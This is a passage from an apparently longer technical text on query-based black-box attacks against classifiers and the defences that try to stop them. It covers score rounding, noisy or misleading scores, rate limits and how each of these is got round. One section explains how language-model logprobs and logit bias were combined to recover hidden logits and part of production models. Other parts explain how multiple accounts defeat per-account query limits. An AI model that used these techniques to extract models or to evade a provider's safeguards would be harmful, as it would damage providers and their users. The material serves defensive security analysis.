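Shortening the list of scores also hinders targeted attacks most. An untargeted SimBA attack needs only the true label's score. That label has the highest score until the attack succeeds, so returning only the top label and its score does not hinder the attack.

Returning a second label helps an attacker because it identifies the top label's strongest rival, and knowing that rival accounted for most of the benefit of Tariolle and Yger's method. An untargeted attacker may therefore gain more when the model returns two labels instead of one than when it returns a thousand instead of two.

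### Rounding and the size of the step

A provider can also keep returning scores but with fewer digits. Suppose the lender rounds to one decimal place:

| Application | Exact score | Returned score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.2689 | 0.3 |
| (1.1, 1) | 0.3100 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1.1) | 0.2891 | 0.3 |
| (1.4, 1) | 0.4502 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1.4) | 0.3543 | 0.4 |

With steps of 0.1, the rounded score is 0.3 every time, so the applicant learns nothing. With steps of 0.4, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for a and to 0.4 for b. These increases of 0.2 and 0.1 give the applicant the direction (2, 1) again.

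In general, let q be the rounding interval, g the slope of the score and h the size of the step. The exact score changes by about g × h. If that is at least q, the returned score must change too. If it is smaller, the returned score changes with a probability of about g × h / q, provided the exact score is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval. To be sure of seeing a change, the attacker needs

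h ≥ q / g

For the lender, that means a step of about 0.25 in a and 0.51 in b. If the scores are rounded ten times as coarsely, the steps must be ten times as large.

The applicant who took steps of 0.4 was somewhat lucky. Rounding can make the measured slope wrong by up to q / h, which is 0.25 here, more than the true slope for b (0.197). Steps of 0.39 would have returned 0.4 for both figures and suggested the direction (1, 1). That direction is 18 degrees off, but it still reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.471, about 5 percent further than the nearest point. Large steps have another drawback in a neural network, because the slopes may be different by the time the score changes.

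The applicant can get around the rounding by finding the point where the returned score switches from 0.3 to 0.4. Binary search finds it 0.19 away along a and 0.38 away along b, and the inverses of those distances have a ratio of 2 to 1. The same method works with bare labels, but here it is applied to a boundary created by rounding. Rounding to one decimal place in effect creates eleven ordered labels, from 0.0 to 1.0, with ten boundaries between them. A bare "accept" or "reject" leaves only one boundary, which is more than twice as far from the applicant at (1, 1). Rounding can therefore never protect a decision better than removing the score, and the finer the rounding, the closer the next boundary.

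How much rounding hinders an attacker also depends on the scores themselves. In the attack on the bagel photograph, "grand piano" started at 0.0006 percent and had the highest score at just over 0.6 percent. If the service had given scores from 0 to 1, rounded to one decimal place, it would have returned 0.0 for "grand piano" throughout, even when the attack succeeded. The attacker would have had to start from a picture of a piano instead. But if the service had returned the logarithms of its scores, the same rounding would have hidden very little, because the logarithm rose from −12.0 to −5.1 during the attack.

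### A precedent in face recognition

Biometric systems had this problem years before anyone attacked ImageNet networks. A face-recognition system reduces a photograph to a template, a compact set of numbers, and compares it with a person's stored template. This produces a match score, which is higher when the two are more likely to show the same face. In 1999 Soutar and colleagues described a "hill-climbing" attack on such systems. The attacker submits a face, makes small changes and keeps those that raise the match score, much as in SimBA. The system accepts the resulting image, which also resembles the enrolled person, although vendors had claimed that nobody could recover a face from a template.

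In 2001 the BioAPI Consortium, which wrote a standard interface for biometric software, recommended returning match scores only in fixed steps, so that a small change to the image would normally leave the score unchanged. Adler (2004) tested this measure in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*. His search first made one quarter of the image worse until the score was just below a rounding threshold. A small improvement in the opposite quarter could then raise the score over the threshold and change the returned score. The lender's applicant could likewise move to a point just short of an exact score of 0.35 and test small changes there.

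Adler attacked a commercial face-recognition product using five faces and three levels of rounding. He converted the match scores into a confidence, meaning the probability that two images really show the same person. At the coarsest level, one step in the score changed the confidence by at most 10.6 percent. These are his results for a representative face, which started at a confidence of 0.229:

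| Rounding level | Confidence after 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (in effect none) | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | 0.978 |

The confidence ended above 95 percent for all five faces, even with the coarsest rounding. Each run made 135,000 comparisons and took about two hours on a desktop computer of the time.

Rounding slowed the search and lowered the final confidence. Adler calculated that the face produced at the coarsest level of rounding would not get past a system set to let in only 1 percent of impostors. But he considered that level severe, because it removed much of the score information that legitimate software needs, and he expected a longer search to do better. In a later paper, *Vulnerabilities in biometric encryption systems*, he limits his claim to "reasonable" rounding, meaning steps worth about 10 percent of confidence. The sample was only five faces, but for all of them,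 rounding that left the scores usable did not prevent the attack.

The remaining option was to return only "match" or "no match". *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) says that whether such systems were safe had been an open question, and reports that these answers are enough to recover a template almost exactly and produce a picture of the face from it. The attacker must be able to submit a great many templates directly, which someone who can only hold photographs up to a camera can't do.

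### Log-probabilities from language models

A large language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 tokens, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The natural logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, or logprob. If a developer asks the model to answer only "spam" or "personal", the logprob of the answer can serve as a confidence score.

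Until 2024, OpenAI and Google let customers see the logprobs of a few top tokens. They also offered a logit bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before softmax, which developers use to encourage or ban particular words. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that customers could combine the two options to recover scores that the short list left out. Suppose the email sorter from earlier returns only its top two labels but lets the user add 10 to the logit for "personal". That label rises to first place, 7 ahead of "spam". The user can then subtract the 10 to learn that "personal" was originally 3 behind "spam", which the short list was supposed to hide.

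Their aim was model extraction, not a changed decision. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole final layer of two of its older models for under $20 and the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal representation. They also measured how well an attacker can recover the hidden logits when the service returns less and less. All three versions in the table need some form of logit bias:

| What the service returns | Precision of the recovered logits | Queries per logit |
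|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | 23.0 bits | 0.25 |
| Top logprob, with only two bias values allowed | 6.1 bits | 1.0 |
| No logprobs | 18.0 bits | 3.7 |

Without any logprobs, the attacker adjusts the biases until the top token changes, which is a label-only search. This search took about 15 times as many queries as the first method and was nearly as precise. The method in the middle row is the least precise because its restricted bias makes the calculation numerically unstable.

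Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days of confidentiality, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the researchers' accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies limited the use of logprobs and logit bias in the same query, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. According to the paper, having both options cuts the cost by a factor of ten. Companies that had never offered a logit bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable.

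OpenAI's current models return less than that compromise would allow. *Create a model response*, the reference for OpenAI's main interface, still lists logprobs as an optional output. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to request them unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", meaning it answers without working through the problem first. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not and so cannot return logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra.

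OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe this as a security measure. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user traces the pattern back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. There may be a technical reason, since the probability of a final word is weak evidence about an answer that the model reached through pages of intermediate text. OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, returns scores with sixteen decimal places.

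Some of the digits in a returned score have no legitimate use. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) shows that 20 logprobs from one request reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. Logprobs differ from logits by a shared constant, so the method is to look for a constant that turns all 20 values into numbers the format can represent. It worked on several OpenAI models and on Google's Gemini 2.0. Rounding logprobs to two or three decimal places would probably defeat it, and few customers would notice.

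### What honest users lose

Customers do notice when scores disappear altogether. In another forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used logprobs as a rough measure of confidence in classification labels reports that they came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format. Others asked for logprobs to return, or for another way to measure confidence. Microsoft offers logprobs with some speech transcriptions so that customers can judge the model's confidence. With such a score, a company can send doubtful cases to a person and automate the rest. Without it, a developer can sometimes ask the same question 50 times and count the answers, but an honest customer then pays for 50 times as many queries, just as an attacker does.

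Customers also use scores to set their own thresholds. A children's site and a film archive will want to remove different images, so a single label from the provider can't suit both. Coarse rounding interferes with these thresholds. The war-film frame in OpenAI's example scored 0.8599 for violence, which rounds to 0.9 at one decimal place, so a customer who removes images scoring 0.9 or above would remove it by mistake. A provider could instead let customers choose a threshold and return only a label. But a customer who can change the threshold with every query can use binary search to find the score to three decimal places in ten queries. The provider would have to let customers change the threshold only rarely, for much the same reason that OpenAI and Google restricted logit bias.

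A lender can handle appeals without attaching a score to every answer. The score matters on appeal because a rejected applicant with 0.49 has a better case for a second look than one with 0.02, but the lender can disclose it only when someone appeals, or have an employee check it. For a complicated model, one score per appeal gives an attacker very little information. But this lender's formula is simple enough that three exact scores reveal all of it, so three applicants could work it out by comparing their letters.

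Auditors, by contrast, need scores for many cases. If they see only labels, they can't check whether the model is right nine times out of ten on inputs it scores at 0.9. In *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson and colleagues, who found the weakness in language-model services at the same time as Carlini and colleagues, propose using the same outputs to detect when a provider has changed a model without announcing it. They argue that some of this transparency is worth keeping.

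A provider can also restrict who receives the scores. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and returns separate signals for suspected abuse material and suspected AI-generated material, to help organisations decide which images a person should review first. Only organisations approved by OpenAI can use it. To alter an image until it passed, an offender would first need access to an approved organisation's account, or to a website that uses the classifier and lets uploaders see the outcome.

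## Do noisy or misleading scores stop the search?

A provider whose customers need scores can alter them slightly before returning them, so that an attacker learns less by comparing two answers. Some of these defences add random errors, and others add errors designed to steer the search in the wrong direction.

### Random noise on the input or the output

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studied one of the simplest versions, in which the service adds a small random number to every input value before the model processes it, and draws new numbers for each query. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested the same idea against eight attacks and reported that even small noise neutralises most of them, with almost no loss of accuracy or speed. Boundary defence (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds the noise to the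 model's logits instead.

The effect of input noise depends on its size relative to the attacker's test changes. Suppose the attacker adds μ times a random pattern and the service adds ν times another. Over a short distance the score is nearly linear, so each change moves it by an amount proportional to the change's size. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore about ν/μ. In the analysis by Qin and colleagues, the limit on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². If the noise is twice as large as the test change, the limit is about 15 times the limit without noise.

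Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that this is an upper limit on the number of queries the attack needs, while a defender wants to know the minimum.

The attacker also chooses μ, the size of the test changes. When μ and the size of the defender's noise, ν, were both 0.01, NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images. Qin and colleagues say that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, overestimated the protection from small noise because the attacker can choose μ. But larger test changes also make the measured slopes less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1 to 22.8 percent.

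### What averaging costs

An attacker can also send the same query several times and average the answers. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score it returns. Raising b from 1 to 1.1 really increases the applicant's score by 0.02. A pair of queries, one at each point, gives a difference with a standard error of √2 × 0.1, or 0.141, because both answers are noisy. The score would appear to fall 44 percent of the time. Averaging n pairs reduces the error:

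standard error = √2 × 0.1 / √n

Reducing the estimate's typical error to 0.01 takes 200 pairs, or 400 queries. The estimate then has the right sign about 98 percent of the time. Measuring the effect of *a* as well takes another 200 queries, so the applicant needs 600 queries instead of the 3 that were enough without noise.

Larger steps greatly reduce the number of queries needed for averaging. Raising b by 0.4 increases the score by 0.085, and averaging 11 pairs is enough to reduce the error to half that increase. Both figures together take 33 queries.

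Many attacks don't need such precise measurements. NES combines many random directions in each step, so much of the noise cancels without repeated queries. In the ImageNet tests in *Random Logit Scaling*, input noise of 0.01 lowered the success rate of NES only from 99.3 to 97.0 percent and raised its mean number of queries from 1,406 to 2,092. The same noise lowered the success rate of Bandits, which corrects its running estimate after every pair of queries, from 99.6 to 53.2 percent.

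Qin and colleagues tested deliberate averaging with noise of 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 64.7 percent of ImageNet images with single queries, 80.0 percent with five repeats and 82.9 percent with ten. NES did slightly worse with repeats, because they used up queries that could have gone into more steps. Qin and colleagues also conclude from their analysis that averaging has a limit, because averaging over input noise gives the mean score of the area around an image, which differs from the score of the image itself.

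They then let each attack use whichever step size and number of repeats worked best. These are the success rates on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network:

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | NES | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 75.5% | 46.4% | 89.9% |
| Noise of 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 71.2% | 57.9% | 39.7% | 85.4% |
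| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 27.6% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 13.6% | 19.0% | 61.4% |

Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, reduces accuracy far more than noise does. But the two work better together than either does alone. Noise by itself stopped Square Attack on only about one image in ten.

### Noise that stays the same for each input

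A provider can prevent simple averaging by computing the noise from the input and a secret key. The same form then always gets the same answer, so sending it 200 times reveals no more than sending it once.

The applicant can instead send 200 forms that differ by a trivial amount, such as a penny of income. If the noise changes abruptly from one form to the next, each form gets a fresh error and averaging works as before. If it changes gradually, neighbouring forms have nearly the same error, and subtracting one score from the other removes almost all of it. To stop this, the noise would have to vary over about the same distance as the applicant's steps, but the applicant can change the step size.

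Fixed noise still has an advantage for honest users, because two people who submit identical forms get identical decisions.

### Reversing the slope

Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. In Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence, Sizhe Chen and colleagues make the returned scores rise where the real ones fall. The service changes the logits after the model produces them, so it doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

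The first version, AAA-linear, divides the margin into intervals of length τ and reverses it within each one. If L is the true margin between the top two logits, then

returned margin = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. With the default τ of 6, a true margin of 5 comes back as 1, and a true margin of 4 comes back as 2. An attacker who has made progress sees the margin grow and discards the change. The returned margin stays within the same interval as the true one, so a very confident answer still looks fairly confident and the label doesn't change.

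An attacker who knows about the defence can simply look for changes that increase the returned margin. The second version, AAA-sine, therefore mixes rising and falling stretches. Its formula simplifies to

returned margin = L + 0.7τ · sin(2πL/τ)

When the true margin is 4.3, the attacker sees about 0.2, and when it is 2, the attacker sees about 5.6. A search that accepts only lower values gets stuck near a true margin of 4.3, and one that accepts only higher values gets stuck elsewhere.

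Two groups have since broken this version with attacks that change direction when they stop making progress. *Random Logit Scaling* introduces one called Pendulum. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.8 percent of images defended by AAA-sine, and the Pendulum version succeeded on 81.4 percent. The mean number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946, so the defence still slowed the attack.

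AAA also adjusts the scores to improve their calibration, or how closely they match the share of answers that are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. In the same paper's tests, AAA-sine reduced this error from 2.68 to 2.20 percent. However, it runs 100 optimisation rounds per answer, which may be too slow for systems that must respond immediately.

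### Gaps in the slope

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always give an attacker some reliable direction to follow. In their Dashed Line Defense (DLD), the returned margin jumps between two lines. Let r be the distance of the true margin L above the start of its interval. The service returns one of

upper line: start of interval + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower line: start of interval + hτ − hr

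Narrow strips of the interval use the two lines alternately. With the published settings (τ = 6, h = 0.3 and strips 0.12 wide), the results look like this:

| True margin | Line | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | upper | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 3.1 | lower | 0.87 |
| 3.0 | upper | 3.90 |
| 1.0 | upper | 2.50 |

An attacker at a true margin of 4.9 who finds a change that lowers it to 4.0 sees a large improvement and accepts the change. From there, every smaller positive margin is reported as more than 0.60, so the attacker rejects any further progress unless a single change alters the label. Searching for higher values doesn't help, because the search then gets stuck on the upper line.

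Fu and colleagues prove that, for a version that picks the line at random, an ordinary search succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, even with unlimited queries, where p is the chance of picking the upper line and ε is the most that one step can change the margin. If p is 0.5, the limit is about 3 percent when ε is 1 and 50 percent when ε is 3.

They advise against the random version. An attacker can repeat a query until both values appear, keep the higher one and follow the upper line, which always falls when the true margin falls. They say this takes five queries on average when both lines are equally likely. The correct average is three, because the second value takes two more queries on average to appear after the first. The fixed version always returns the same value for a given margin, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information.

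They tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 2,500 queries. Besides ordinary Square Attack, they tried one version that reverses direction and another that uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to escape from a trap. The table gives the share of images that a WideResNet-50 network still classified correctly:

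| Defence | Ordinary attack | Reversing attack | Annealing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| AAA-linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| DLD | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

DLD has the best result in its worst column, and the same was true on the other two networks. But the annealing attack is weak even without a defence, leaving 58.1 percent of the images correctly classified, and DLD raises that by less than three percentage points. Annealing therefore escapes nearly all of DLD's traps, and most of the remaining robustness comes from the attack's inefficiency. An attack that escaped the traps more efficiently could do much more damage. The test also favours input noise, because none of the attacks averaged repeated queries.

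DLD takes almost no computing time and never changes the label, but it can distort scores severely. With two labels, a logit margin of 4.0 gives a score of 0.982, which the service would return as 0.646. A margin of 3.0 gives 0.953, which it would return as 0.980. A customer who sends low-scoring cases to a person would send the first case instead of the second, although its original score was higher. Fu and colleagues do not report a calibration error.

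### Multiplying the logits by a random number

Random logit scaling (RLS) is simpler. For each query, the service multiplies all the logits by one random number m, drawn from a range such as 0.5 to 10, and then applies softmax. Because m is positive, the labels stay in the same order. The ratio between any two scores becomes

pᵢ′ / pⱼ′ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)ᵐ

The example email's spam score of 0.644 becomes 0.455 when the random multiplier m is 0.5, and 0.993 when m is 5. An attacker who compares two answers mostly sees the effect of their different multipliers.

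*Random Logit Scaling* tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 network, a budget of 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 10,000 queries. SignHunter, one of the attacks, searches only for the sign of each slope. The success rates were:

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
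| Boundary defence | 2.2 | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

The wider range gives better protection but leaves little of the information in the score. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, the example email gets a spam score of at least 0.9999 in about 99 percent of answers. The ResNet-18 network used for CIFAR-10 is 95.53 percent accurate, so a service that always reported a top score of 1 would have a calibration error of 4.47 percent. RLS with the wide range had an error of 4.48 percent, so it had almost the same effect as replacing every top score with 1. With the narrow range, the error averaged 4.01 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the undefended model.

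Averaging the scores from repeated queries weakens this defence too. Against the narrow range on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 40.5 percent of images with single queries, 55.5 percent with ten repeats and 74.1 percent with a hundred. Against the wide range, its success rate rose from 36.3 percent with single queries to 73.2 percent with a hundred repeats. The number of queries needed is less certain, because the reported mean for the narrow range falls from 5,164 with ten repeats to 974 with 25, which suggests that the two experiments had different limits or counted queries differently.

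The paper didn't test an attack that uses the structure of the scaling. Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the ratios between their differences unchanged, so an answer with three or more scores still contains information that the random multiplier doesn't hide. Softmax scores may be too close to 0 to reveal it, but this doesn't protect a provider that returns the scaled logits themselves, as the paper's threat model assumes.

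### Using the model's own gradients

AAA and DLD change the margin without regard to how it responds to each pixel. In their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), Javeri and colleagues calculate how the scores respond to the input and choose misleading ones accordingly. Let f be the true margin and f̃ the margin between the returned scores. For each query, GCD tries to solve

minimise ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x)

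subject to Σ |yₖ − ỹₖ| ≤ ξ

where yₖ is the true score of class k and ỹₖ the returned one. The returned scores must also form a valid set of probabilities. The product of the two gradients is most negative when they point in opposite directions, so the ideal solution sends the attacker directly away from the boundary. The constraint limits the total change to the scores. With the limit of 0.5 used in the experiments, the service could lower the example email's spam score from 0.644 to 0.394 and share the difference among the other labels.

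GCD's calculation needs the Jacobian, which lists how much each logit changes with each input value, so a provider must have access to the model's parameters. AAA, DLD and RLS require only the ability to change a service's output. An exact solution is too difficult, so GCD assumes that the returned logits would respond to the input in the same way as the true ones. On ImageNet, it changes only 20 of the 1,000 scores before rescaling them all to add up to 1. If the top label has changed, GCD adjusts the scores to restore it. GCD adds about 15 percent to the time for each answer.

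The average total change on ImageNet was 0.58, above the stated limit, presumably because of the adjustments after the optimisation. This was the largest change of any defence in the comparison, followed by RLS with 0.33. Input noise had the smallest, at 0.11. Javeri and colleagues report no calibration error for GCD.

They gave each attack 1,000 queries and a budget of 0.05 in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the success rates were:

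| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 1 | 41.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Boundary defence | 0.6 | 47.7% | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA-sine | 0.1 | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| GCD | 0 | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

GCD was best in most of these tests but not on every network. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, GCD reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.9 to 33.8 percent, while AAA-sine reduced it to 26.7 percent.

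When Square Attack succeeded against GCD on CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most of those successes probably came from the attack's large initial changes to the image. These depend little on the scores, so a defence that only alters scores can do little to stop them.

The explanation for GCD's success is less convincing than the results. On ten ImageNet images, the gradient that an attacker could infer differed from the true one by 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, often by about 50. A direction 50 degrees off still points largely the right way, and NES succeeds on undefended models with estimates almost at right angles to the true gradient. For small random changes, an error of 50 degrees should reverse only about 28 percent of the attacker's comparisons. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their angle measurements don't establish the cause.

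They also tried averaging and Pendulum on the vision transformer, and report a worst-case success rate of 30.1 percent, compared with 33.8 percent for ordinary Square Attack in their main comparison. Neither method made the attack stronger. This is unsurprising, because averaging removes random errors, which GCD doesn't have, and Pendulum was designed to counter AAA. AAA failed against an attack designed for it, but these experiments didn't test GCD against an attack designed for GCD.

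### The same boundary for label-only attacks

AAA, DLD, RLS and GCD all aim to keep the model's top label. This protects accuracy for customers but leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack. *Random Logit Scaling* states that its defence is not effective against such attacks, and Fu and colleagues say that DLD has no effect on them.

An attacker who trusts the misleading scores may do worse than one who discards them. Against RLS with its wide range, Square Attack succeeded on 48.5 percent of ImageNet images. The label-only ADBA-md, with the same perturbation budget and query limit, succeeded on 99.5 percent against an undefended ResNet-50, and RLS would not have changed any of the labels ADBA-md used. So at best, these four defences make an attack as hard as it would be if the service returned only labels. Their advantage over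 hiding the scores depends on how useful the altered scores are to customers.

Noise on the input can change the label as well as the score. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both figures on the form before calculating the decision. An application at (1.5, 1), on the boundary, has a 50 percent chance of acceptance. At (1.4, 1) the chance is 19 percent, and at (1.3, 1) it is 4 percent. A binary search that queries each point only once will sometimes continue in the wrong half of the interval, so the attacker has to repeat queries near the boundary or use a method built for random answers, such as PopSkipJump.

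But the noise also helps the attacker, because the share of acceptances at one point can again stand in for the score. Ilyas and colleagues had to alter each image at random to get such a share, whereas here the service supplies the randomness. If a single acceptance is enough, the applicant at (1.4, 1) doesn't need to search, because submitting the same form repeatedly would get it accepted after about five attempts on average. Keeping the noise the same for each input would prevent this, but the applicant could get new noise by changing the income by a penny.

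## How many queries does it take, and can limits make that too many?

The defences described so far make a search longer but not impossible, so their value depends on the attacker's query budget, the number of queries an attacker can make before money, time or a block stops them. The applicant who needs 600 queries to average out the lender's noise would take more than 16 years if the lender accepts three forms a month, but only minutes if it offers an online calculator without limits.

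### Why the counts differ so much

Published query counts run from one to several million. The broadest comparison is *BlackboxBench*, which implemented 59 attacks in one framework and ran them against the same models and images. It covers 14,950 evaluations, each testing one method against one model, on one dataset, with one goal and one distance measure. Transfer attacks account for 13,332 of these, the 16 score-based attacks for 988, and the 13 label-only attacks for 630. The methods date from 2017 to 2023, so newer ones such as ADBA and ARS-OPT are missing.

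The best query attacks, whether they used the model's scores or only its labels, were hybrids guided by surrogate models. MCG was the best with scores, closely followed by PRGF, and CISA was the best with labels only. Among random-search methods, which need no surrogate, Square Attack was the best with scores and RayS the best with labels. The number of queries an attacker needs therefore depends partly on the surrogate models they have on their own computer, which the provider can't see.

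*TransferBench*, a framework for testing attacks that use several surrogates at once, reports less favourable results. Its 17 settings include different pairings of surrogates and targets, as well as targets trained to resist attack. Existing methods did not carry over to the harder settings, and refining an attack with queries brought little or no benefit. Both results can be right, because *BlackboxBench* compared surrogate-guided attacks with attacks that rely on queries alone, whereas *TransferBench* compared them with attacks that don't use queries to refine the result. When the surrogate closely resembles the target, an attack built on the surrogate alone may work nearly as well as one refined with queries.

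Attacks also succeed much more often with a larger perturbation budget. In the *BlackboxBench* tests of score-based attacks, no method succeeded on more than 31 percent of images when each pixel value could change by only one brightness level out of 255. With 32 levels, NES succeeded on 79 percent of images, and every other method succeeded on all of them.

A larger image has more slopes to estimate, but it also lets the attacker make a larger total change. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the largest possible ℓ2 change is 0.05 × √d, where d is the number of input values. That is 19.4 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and 5.5 for one of 64 × 64. *BlackboxBench* found that all the attacks it tested failed more often on smaller versions of the same images. Shrinking every upload before classifying it may therefore hinder an attacker, although it also makes the classifier less accurate.

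Some networks are harder to attack than others. The researchers divided each attack's average number of queries by its success rate, so a higher figure means a harder target. The figure was usually higher for two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, than for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries in the newer networks, but they base the explanation on pictures of the boundaries around three photographs. Many of the published query counts come from ResNet-50 and may be too low for newer models.

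The number of queries needed varies even more between images than between networks. When the researchers drew five different sets of 1,000 images, the averages barely changed, but results for single images varied widely. Some images resisted every method, apparently because they lay far from the boundary. A query limit therefore protects better against someone who needs one particular photograph to pass than against a spammer with a hundred suitable pictures, who can give up on the difficult ones after a few queries each.

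Defences also differ in how much they depend on a query limit. In the same benchmark, adversarial training lowered the success rate of label-only attacks but hardly changed the number of queries they used. Input noise raised the number of queries much more than it lowered the success rate. A provider that relies on noise therefore also needs a query limit, or a patient attacker will eventually succeed.

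### What theory says about the minimum

A provider would like to know the fewest queries any attack could need, because a limit below that number would be safe. Such a minimum exists for finding the boundary along one line. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so telling apart N equally likely positions takes at least log₂ N queries on average. The applicant who searched a range of 2 with a tolerance of 0.01 had 200 possible positions, so the minimum was about 7.6 queries, and binary search took 8. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, state that binary search has the lowest expected number of queries if the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

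An attack on a neural network can choose among a vast number of lines, and no useful minimum number of queries holds for every classifier. Square Attack's opening stripes fooled VGG-16 at the first attempt on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded, while Lowd and Meek's filter with exactly two acceptable messages forces the attacker to guess or try every message. A minimum for a real model would need assumptions about the shape of its boundary, such as that no wrong label lies within a certain distance of the input. If a provider could prove that for the whole perturbation budget, no number of queries would help the attacker find a wrong label within that budget, and the provider wouldn't need a query limit.

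Most theorems about query attacks, including the convergence proofs for HopSkipJump and ARS-OPT, give upper bounds for particular methods and leave open whether another method could do better.

### From queries to days and dollars

Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day and charges $2.40 per 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues quoted that price in 2018 for a service from Clarifai that detects sexual images. The table applies both figures to four published counts:

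| Attack and goal | Queries | One account | Fifty accounts | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS: any wrong label, from labels only | 328 | 8 hours | 9 minutes | $0.79 |
| NES: a chosen label, from all scores | 11,550 | 12 days | 5.5 hours | $28 |
| ARS-OPT on a coarse grid: a chosen label, from labels only | 20,000 | 20 days | 10 hours | $48 |
| NES with rebuilt scores (2018): a chosen label, from labels only | 2.7 million | 7.4 years | 54 days | $6,480 |

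These attacks differed in goal, network and perturbation budget, so the rows don't show the effect of any single change. RayS has the lowest count, even though it receives only labels, because any wrong label counts as success. For ARS-OPT, 20,000 is the number of queries after which the researchers measured the average change to the image, not the number that a typical success takes. Still, the ARS-OPT row is a better guide to current label-only attacks than the 7.4 years in the last row.

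The times assume that the service spaces queries evenly over the day. If it only counts them and resets the count at midnight, an attacker can send 328 queries in a few minutes without reaching the limit. The query counts for RayS and both NES attacks are medians, so about half of the attempts take longer.

Price was a weak obstacle even in 2018. Clarifai's rate started at $2.40 per 1,000 predictions and applied only after the first 2,500. If those were free, the RayS attack would have cost nothing and the 11,550-query attack about $22. Prices may have changed in the eight years since, but even at ten times the old rate, the 20,000 queries would cost $480. These sums are small compared with what offenders such as the Shanghai tax fraudsters can gain. OpenAI's moderation service is free, so rate limits are the only restriction on a search there.

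Extra accounts weaken any per-account limit. An attacker can combine the answers because the model's output doesn't usually depend on who is asking. The attacker can send the 50 queries in one NES step from 50 accounts at once. In a binary search, each query depends on the previous answer, so the queries must be sent one at a time, but each can still come from a different account. A service that adapts its scores to each user, as Proofpoint says its newer spam engine does, would be harder to search this way because answers from different accounts might be inconsistent.

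### When a refusal costs more than an acceptance

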